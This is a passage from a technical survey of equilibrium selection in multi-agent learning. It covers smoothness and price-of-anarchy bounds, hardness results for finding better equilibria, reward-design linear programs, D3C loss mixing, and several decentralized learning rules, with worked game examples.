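Such ratios are most plausible in games with many players, where each has little influence on the rest. Anagnostides and Sandholm cite a result by Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues for large auctions in which each bidder stays away with some constant probability. With n bidders, the smoothness ratio approaches 1 with an error of order 1/√n. However, the payoffs in these auctions do not satisfy the linearity assumption, and it is not known whether the convergence theorem extends to them.

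Convergence can fail when the smoothness ratio is further from 1. Anagnostides and Sandholm construct a two-player game with a ratio of at least 1/8, in which each player has four strategies. When they simulated optimistic gradient descent on this game, the Nash gap stayed above 0.046 throughout. The welfare guarantee of 1/8 still holds because it does not depend on convergence.

Learning can achieve high welfare without converging. In the original two-player version of Shapley's game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to randomise equally over their three strategies, which gives 2/3 of the optimal welfare. The smoothness bound is 0. Yet in simulation, players using optimistic gradient descent rarely chose the same strategy, so welfare came close to the optimum even though play did not converge.

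A theorem on a related algorithm, clairvoyant gradient descent, turns this observation into a small general improvement. Instead of last round's payoffs, each player uses a close approximation of the payoffs in the round about to be played. There are two possibilities:

- In some round, all players are close to best responding. Welfare in that round is then at least that of the worst approximate Nash equilibrium.
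- In every round, some player has a substantial gain available. The sum of regrets is then very negative, which pushes average welfare above the smoothness bound.

If the worst approximate Nash equilibrium is better than the smoothness bound, the players do better than the bound in at least one round, and their average play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria. But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In the coordination game with b = 1/2, we calculate that it raises the bound from 25% to about 25.05%, although the worst Nash equilibrium achieves 33%.

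### The difficulty of finding a better equilibrium

Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can always find a coarse correlated equilibrium better than the worst one, unless P = NP. Their result concerns games with many players and a short description, such as congestion games. If the full payoff table is small enough to write down, linear programming finds the best coarse correlated equilibrium.

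The proof starts with n agents for whom it is NP-hard to decide whether any joint action has a total reward of at least k. It then gives each agent an additional safe action, and chooses a number v that is at least k/n but less than k:

- If nobody plays safe, the agents split the total reward of their joint action equally.
- If exactly one agent plays safe, it earns k/n and the others earn nothing.
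- If two or more play safe, each of them earns v/n and the others earn nothing.

Everyone playing safe is an equilibrium with welfare v, and it is the worst coarse correlated equilibrium because each agent can always secure v/n by playing safe. If some original joint action is worth at least k, the best original joint action is also an equilibrium, since an agent that switched to playing safe would earn only k/n.

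Suppose that a coarse correlated equilibrium has welfare above v. Outcomes in which anyone plays safe have welfare of at most v, so the agents must sometimes play an original joint action. Switching to the safe action never hurts an agent when someone is already playing safe, so the original joint actions must give each agent, on average, at least the k/n it could get by playing safe alone. At least one original joint action therefore has welfare of k or more. Deciding whether any equilibrium is better than the worst one thus answers the original NP-hard question.

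The constructed game is a kind of coordination game, in which agents can either cooperate on something difficult or settle for something safe. If a joint action worth k exists, then with 100 agents and v = k/100, the worst equilibrium has at most 1% of the welfare of the best one.

Barman and Ligett extend the result to approximate equilibria. If some problem in NP has no efficient randomised algorithm, it is hard to find an equilibrium that is accurate to within 1/(2n³) and has at least 1 + 1/n times the welfare of the worst equilibrium. No-regret learners reach this accuracy in polynomial time, so no efficient learning rule can guarantee this improvement in every such game. The result also holds for potential games, because the game constructed in the proof is one, and it can be represented as a one-state Markov potential game. Under the same assumption, the convergence theorems for independent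 policy gradient therefore cannot be strengthened to guarantee a better equilibrium than the worst in all Markov potential games.

Some classes of games are exceptions. Barman and Ligett show that one can efficiently compute a nearly optimal approximate correlated equilibrium if one can nearly maximise welfare minus a weighted sum of players' gains from deviating. They show how to do this maximisation for games in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as total output in a market. Their method runs centrally and uses everyone's payoffs, so independent learners could not run it.

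Computational hardness can also imply that learners converge. Anagnostides and Sandholm consider classes of games in which it is NP-hard to find any outcome noticeably better than the smoothness bound. If the sum of optimistic gradient learners' regrets were very negative, their average welfare would exceed the bound, and they would have solved an NP-hard problem efficiently. So unless P = NP, the sum cannot be very negative, and the earlier argument shows that the learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

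### Limits that apply to every choice of rewards

A designer who can choose the agents' rewards might try to remove the bad equilibria. *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2014) showed that the difficulty of the underlying optimisation problem limits how well this can work.

In many large games, a known algorithm computes a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. If every correlated equilibrium achieved more than a share c of the optimal welfare, this algorithm would approximate the optimum to within that share. So if such an approximation is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, some games must have a correlated equilibrium that achieves a share of c or less. This result applies to every reward rule that is efficient to compute and leaves expected payoffs easy to calculate, provided that the agents can still produce the optimal outcome.

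Roughgarden proves similar limits for approximate mixed equilibria under a slightly stronger assumption. In congestion games whose costs are polynomials of degree d, it is NP-hard to approximate the minimum total cost to within a factor of (βd)^(d/2), for some constant β > 0. The worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost is therefore at least this large, even under other efficient rules for charging the players.

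These limits do not explain the loss in the two-agent coordination game, because anyone who sees its payoff table can find (A, A) at once. The agents may still end at (B, B), where neither can do better by changing its action alone. Hardness rules out a learning rule that selects good equilibria efficiently in all large games, but such a rule may still exist for small games or for classes with helpful structure.

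### The case for a guarantee that covers every equilibrium

Roughgarden defends worst-case bounds by arguing that they remove the need to predict which outcome selfish behaviour will produce. Players may fail to coordinate on one of several equilibria or be unable to compute any. A bound that covers all coarse correlated equilibria still holds in these cases.

The smoothness bound has an advantage over a theorem that a particular learning rule selects the best equilibrium. Such a theorem typically needs every agent to follow the rule, so it may no longer apply if one agent runs different software or retains behaviour from earlier training. In the coordination game, two learners with different no-regret algorithms earn at least 1/3 on average in the long run, whatever their starting points and even if their play never converges. An agent that assumed they would select (A, A) could earn nothing.

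The value of this robustness depends on the game. If (B, B) gives a reward of 0.01, the guarantee covers less than 1% of the optimum, and a selection rule that works only most of the time would be far better. The guarantee is low because the agents' actions are complements, so A is valuable only if the other agent also plays it. Smoothness bounds are much stronger when actions are substitutes, as in valid utility games, because an agent that switches alone then still gets much of the benefit.

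In some of these games, a worst-case guarantee is about as good as any simple design could offer. For fractionally subadditive valuations, Roughgarden's barriers show that no simple auction can improve on the 63% that simultaneous first-price auctions guarantee. "Simple" here means roughly that bidders have far fewer possible bids than possible valuations. If extra items bring diminishing returns, the barrier is 1 − 1/(2e), or about 82%, and Roughgarden leaves open whether some simple auction does better than 63%.

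## Changing the rewards or the learning rule to get closer to the optimum

A smoothness bound holds for a given set of rewards and any learning rule with low regret, but the designers of a multi-agent system can often choose both. Better rewards can raise the share of the optimum that every equilibrium achieves, and a suitable learning rule can lead the agents away from the bad equilibria that remain.

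### Computing the best reward rule

Gairing's sharing rule raised the guarantee in the covering game from 50% to about 63% of the optimum. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden show how to compute the best such rule for any welfare function that is a sum over separate resources.

One of their examples assigns vehicles to targets. Suppose each of two vehicles succeeds at a target with probability 1/2. If the target's value is 2, one vehicle contributes 1 on average and two together contribute 1.5. A lone vehicle receives a reward of 1, and the designer must choose the reward t that each vehicle receives if both choose the same target.

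If t is too low, the vehicles avoid each other too much. Suppose each of two vehicles is alone at a target of value 2. Each could instead take the other's target together with a small extra one, worth 1 − t to a lone vehicle. A vehicle that switches alone receives t + (1 − t) = 1, the same as before, so it has no reason to move. But if both switched, welfare would rise from 2 to 4 − 2t. This equilibrium therefore achieves 1/(2 − t) of the optimum.

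If t is too high, the vehicles crowd together. Suppose both choose the same target, and one could move to another target worth t to a lone vehicle. Again, it has no reason to move, although moving would raise welfare from 1.5 to 1 + t.

The two losses are equal at t = 0.8, where both equilibria achieve 5/6 of the optimum. No other equilibrium under this rule is worse, so the guarantee is 5/6, or about 83%. The guarantee is 80% if the vehicles split the value equally (t = 0.75) and 67% if each receives its marginal contribution (t = 0.5).

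A linear program balances all such cases at once. Let w(k) be the welfare from a resource with k users and F(k) the payoff of each user. For a given resource, let a be the number of agents that use it only at the equilibrium, b the number that use it only in the optimum, and x the number that use it in both. The program looks for payoffs F and the smallest μ such that

w(b+x) ≤ (1+μ) w(a+x) + b F(a+x+1) − a F(a+x)

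for all combinations of up to n agents. If we add up the last two terms over all resources, we get the agents' total gain from switching one at a time to their parts of the optimum. The result is the generalised smoothness condition with λ = 1, so the guaranteed share is 1/(1+μ).

Ordinary smoothness would not have justified the rule for the vehicles, because two vehicles at the same target receive 1.6 in total while welfare is only 1.5. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) gives the program, which has n + 1 unknowns. The number of constraints grows like n², regardless of how many strategies each agent has. The designer needs to know the form of the welfare function and the maximum number of agents, but not which resources each agent can choose.

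### A better worst equilibrium can mean a worse best one

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, show that raising the guarantee for the worst equilibrium can lower the guarantee for the best one. They study covering problems in which each agent picks one resource and knows only the values of its own options and how many agents cover each of them. If a reward rule guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimum at every equilibrium, then in some games even the best equilibrium achieves no more than that. If a rule always makes the optimum an equilibrium, it cannot guarantee more than 1/2 of the optimum at every equilibrium.

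For two agents, the linear program's solution gives each agent half of a site's value when both cover it, which guarantees 2/3 of the optimum. Suppose agent 1 can cover only site x, worth 1, while agent 2 can cover x or site y, worth 0.49. Agent 2 gets 0.5 at x and 0.49 at y, so it chooses x and leaves y uncovered. This is the only equilibrium, and its welfare is 1 out of a possible 1.49, or 67%. If rewards were marginal contributions, agent 2 would get nothing at x and would cover y.

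The reward for sharing a site improves the worst equilibrium, but here it also stops the optimum from being an equilibrium. Giving every agent the full welfare as its reward doesn't avoid the trade-off, because this still guarantees only 1/2 of the optimal welfare. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that if the agents also know, roughly, the highest value of any uncovered resource, a reward rule can guarantee 1 − 1/e of the optimal welfare at every equilibrium and keep the optimum as an equilibrium.

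### Agents that mix their losses

A designer who cannot work out good rewards in advance might let the agents adjust them during training. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this. It uses losses, so the price of anarchy is at least 1 and lower is better.

Each agent i divides responsibility for its loss fᵢ among the group. It assigns a share Aᵢⱼ to agent j, and its shares add up to 1. Agent j then tries to reduce its mixed loss

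Lⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ fᵢ.

For example, agent 1 might bear 90% of its own loss, 30% of agent 2's and 50% of agent 3's. Mixing never changes the total loss, so the agents cannot improve their results by inventing rewards. In the experiments, each agent initially bears 99% of its own loss.

The agents choose the shares to reduce an estimate of the price of anarchy. Computing the true value would require finding both the optimum and the worst equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues instead consider only the joint strategies on the short line between the agents' current strategies and their next ones. For a small step size Δt, and up to an error of order Δt², they use the smoothness inequality to prove that this local price of anarchy is at most the largest value, over all agents i, of

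1 + Δt × max(0, d(log Lᵢ)/dt + ‖∇ᵢLᵢ‖² / (μ̄Lᵢ)).

Here ∇ᵢLᵢ is the gradient of Lᵢ with respect to agent i's strategy, and μ̄ is a chosen upper bound on μ. The proof assumes positive losses with Lipschitz gradients.

When μ̄ = 1, the formula adds back ‖∇ᵢLᵢ‖², the rate at which agent i's own gradient step reduces its loss. This leaves only the effect of the other agents' steps, so the bound is above 1 exactly when the others' learning raises some agent's loss.

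The update is a simplified version of this. Agent i moves its shares in the direction that reduces max(0, dLᵢ/dt + ε), for a small constant ε, with an optional penalty for departing from selfish shares. An agent would need the other agents' loss functions to calculate this direction exactly, so in reinforcement learning it changes its shares at random and keeps the change for a random number of training steps. If its return falls, it moves its shares the opposite way. The agents must broadcast their rewards at every step, so they are not independent learners.

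Gemp and colleagues tested the method in five settings:

- **Traffic.** Four drivers travel between the same two points. Without a shortcut, they split evenly over two routes and each takes 65 minutes. With it, selfish drivers all use the shortcut and take 80 minutes, a ratio of about 1.23. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. With D3C, the average ratio over 1,000 runs was close to 1.
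- **Prisoner's dilemma.** In a ten-player version with smooth losses, gradient descent leads to an equilibrium with a ratio of 10/9. D3C reduced it to 1.
- **Trust-Your-Brother.** A predator chases two agents, and one can escape only if the other moves out of the way at a small cost to itself. D3C came close to the highest total return over 1,000 runs.
- **Coins.** Two agents collect coins on a 5×5 grid. Any coin earns its collector 1, but taking the other agent's type costs that agent 2. Over ten runs, D3C approached the return of agents trained to maximise the total, though the agents sometimes stopped cooperating for a while and then resumed.
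- **Cleanup.** Five agents eat apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river. Training for the total return always left two agents cleaning while three ate. With D3C, the agents took turns and all earned something, and both total and individual returns were higher than with selfish training.

In these problems, agents gain at one another's expense. D3C cannot help when the agents' interests already align but they have settled on a bad equilibrium. In a team game, every mixed loss is a multiple of the common loss, so mixing leaves the equilibria unchanged. In the two-agent coordination example, agents at (B, B) would stay there, and the local bound would be 1 because neither agent's learning hurts the other.

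### Content and discontent agents

Coordination problems call for a different learning rule. Marden, Young and Pao (2014) designed one for repeated one-shot games in which each agent sees only its own payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each agent remembers a benchmark action and the payoff it brought, and is either content or discontent:

1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that it tries another with a tiny probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of agents. A discontent agent picks an action at random.
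2. A content agent stays content if its action and payoff both match the benchmark.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes its latest action and payoff u as its new benchmark. It becomes content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

Suppose both agents in the coordination example are content at (B, B), where each earns 1/2. If one experiments with A, both earn 0, almost certainly become discontent, and start trying actions at random. If they reach (A, A), where each earns 1, both accept it with certainty. If they return to (B, B), each accepts with probability √ε, so both do with probability ε. The agents are therefore more likely to settle on an outcome with a higher total payoff, while leaving any outcome requires an equally rare experiment. As ε shrinks, they spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest welfare. Such long-run outcomes are called stochastically stable.

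Wang and Wu (2026) point out in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* that the selected outcome need not be an equilibrium. For instance, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the rule selects mutual cooperation, although each agent could gain by defecting.

The theorem requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that however we divide the agents into two groups, each group can always change the payoff of someone in the other. Without this, discontent may not spread. The original covering game is not interdependent, because agent 2 earns 0 when it does nothing, whatever agent 1 does. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the theorem to interdependent games with independent random disturbances. According to *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026), Menon and Baras replaced interdependence with a weaker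 condition by letting the agents tell one another whether they are content.

The rule is slow because experiments must be rare. With ε = 0.01, each content agent experiments about once in 10,000 rounds when there are two agents, and about once in 10²⁰ rounds when there are ten. The theorem describes only the limit and gives no finite-time bound. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* cites two later methods with explicit logarithmic finite-time guarantees, but their agents also exchange signals.

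### Independent learners that reach the team optimum

In a game with states, an agent cannot judge a policy by a single payoff, because the policy's effects unfold over many steps. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel solve this by dividing time into long phases. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own costs, and does not need to know that other agents exist. During a phase, each agent runs Q-learning while following one deterministic policy, except for occasional random actions. Because everyone's policy is fixed, the environment is stationary for long enough for each agent to learn accurate Q-values.

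At the end of the phase, each agent adds up the Q-values of its policy over all states to get a cost score. It compares this with its lowest score from a window of recent phases, allowing a small tolerance:

- If the new score is about as low, the agent is satisfied. It switches to a random policy with a very small probability γ, and otherwise keeps its policy or moves to a best response.
- If the score is higher, the agent picks a random policy with a much larger probability κ.

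The window must be limited because Q-values are noisy. An agent that remembered every score might hold out forever for a low cost it once estimated by mistake.

The guarantee covers team games and, more generally, games in which all agents strictly prefer the same set of joint policies. It requires that the agents can get from any state to any other, that they change policies at the same time, and that the tolerances are small enough for the game. For any ε > 0, if the phases and windows are long enough and γ is small enough, the probability that the agents are using an optimal joint policy eventually stays above 1 − ε. If the agents know a cost level in advance that separates optimal policies from all others, a variant converges to an optimal policy with probability 1.

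The proof starts from an idealised process in which the agents can tell whether their joint policy is optimal. Let Γ be the sum of the agents' values of γ. Let P be the product over agents of κ divided by the agent's number of deterministic policies, which is a lower bound on the chance of jumping straight to an optimal joint policy. The long-run share of phases with an optimal policy is then at least

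P / (P + Γ).

This argument relies on blind search, so the guaranteed time grows with the number of joint policies. Two agents with two actions and ten states have 1,024 deterministic policies each. Even with κ close to 1, finding a unique optimum this way takes about a million phases on average, or about five billion steps at 5,000 steps per phase. Best responses can speed up the search, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

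Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a much smaller team game with two agents, two states and two actions each. In the high-cost state, the agents can incur a cost of 10 and probably stay there, or coordinate on a choice that costs 13 but usually leads to the low-cost state. The game has one optimal policy and three worse equilibria. With phases of 5,000 to 10,000 steps and γ = 0.001, the agents' joint policy was optimal more than 90% of the time.

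### Testing beliefs about the other agents

*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) studies selection in one-shot games where the agents' interests may differ. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. After a long epoch, the player may test the belief against the actions it has observed. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. Otherwise, it still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(U), where ξ is a small number, f is an increasing function and U is the player's expected payoff.

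The tests remove beliefs that don't match actual play, so only approximate Nash equilibria can last. At each equilibrium, the player with the lowest f(U) is the most likely to disturb it. As ξ tends to zero, the players therefore spend nearly all epochs at the equilibria that maximise the lowest f(U).

In one of the paper's examples, each player earns 4 if both hunt a stag and 3 if both hunt hares. With f(U) = U and ξ = 0.1, a player whose belief passes the test explores with probability 1/1,000 at the hare equilibrium and 1/10,000 at the stag equilibrium. The learning process therefore favours the stag equilibrium, but slowly. To detect beliefs that exceed the test's tolerance by 0.1, the paper's formula requires epochs of about 7,600 rounds. Even if both players tested after every epoch, they would stay at the hare equilibrium for almost four million rounds on average before either explored.

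The best equilibrium for the worst-off player need not have the highest welfare. Between equilibria with payoffs (5, 1) and (2, 2), the process selects (2, 2), although its total is lower. A player can also exploit the rule. In another example, the equilibria have payoffs (2, 1) and (1, 2). If player 2 uses f(U) = U − 0.1 while player 1 uses f(U) = U, player 2 explores a little more readily, and the process selects (1, 2), which player 2 prefers.

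Wang and Wu extended the method to discounted Markov games. It works even if players observe only noisy signals of the others' actions, as long as these signals can reveal the others' policies. In a team game, all players have the same value, so the highest minimum value is also the highest common value, and the process selects an approximately optimal equilibrium. But the players need a model of the rewards and transitions to compute their best responses, and they must coordinate their epochs and restarts. Wang and Wu also note that the number of states limits how far the method scales.

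Their main application shows that selecting an equilibrium that is good for the agents can harm other people. In a repeated market where firms choose how much to produce, the selected equilibria give every firm more than the lowest profit at the competitive equilibrium, provided the firms are patient, remember enough past signals and observe the market accurately enough. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. This is a success if welfare is defined as the sum of the players' payoffs, because that sum leaves out the customers.

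### Knowledge, guarantees and time

| Approach | What someone must know | What the theory guarantees | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness bound | The analyst needs λ and μ | Average welfare of at least λ/(1+μ) of the optimum for all no-regret learners | Error of order 1/√T or better in one-shot games, often slower in Markov games |
| Optimal reward rule | The designer needs the welfare function and the maximum number of agents | The highest possible worst-case share | As for smoothness |
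| D3C | Agents need one another's rewards | A local bound, but no share of the global optimum | No known rate |
| Content and discontent agents | Agents need their own payoffs | Highest welfare almost all the time in interdependent games | No finite deadline for the original rule |
| Team-optimal independent learning | Agents need the state, their own costs and synchronised phases | Team optimum almost all the time | No explicit rate; blind search grows with the number of joint policies |
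| Hypothesis testing | Agents need a model of their payoffs and signals of others' actions | Approximate equilibrium with the highest minimum (transformed) payoff | No explicit rate; long epochs and rare exploration |

The long convergence times are partly unavoidable. Barman and Ligett's hardness result rules out an efficient learning rule that always improves on the worst equilibrium in large games. A theorem about the limit can guarantee the optimum because it does not limit the time needed to reach it.

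The selection theorems also depend on every agent following the prescribed rule. For example, an agent that never becomes discontent could keep a team at (B, B) forever. The linear program's guarantee, like other smoothness bounds, still holds if the agents use different no-regret algorithms.

The choice of learning rule therefore affects which rewards are best. When agents receive their marginal contributions, welfare is a potential for the game, so the optimum is always an equilibrium. Wang and Wu cite variants of log-linear learning that select the maximum of a potential. Under these variants, agents usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes. A designer who can install such a rule in every agent, and can wait long enough, should use marginal contributions, even though they guarantee only half of the optimum at the worst equilibrium. If the designer cannot control how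 the agents learn, the reward rule from the linear program is safer, although it may rule out the optimum.
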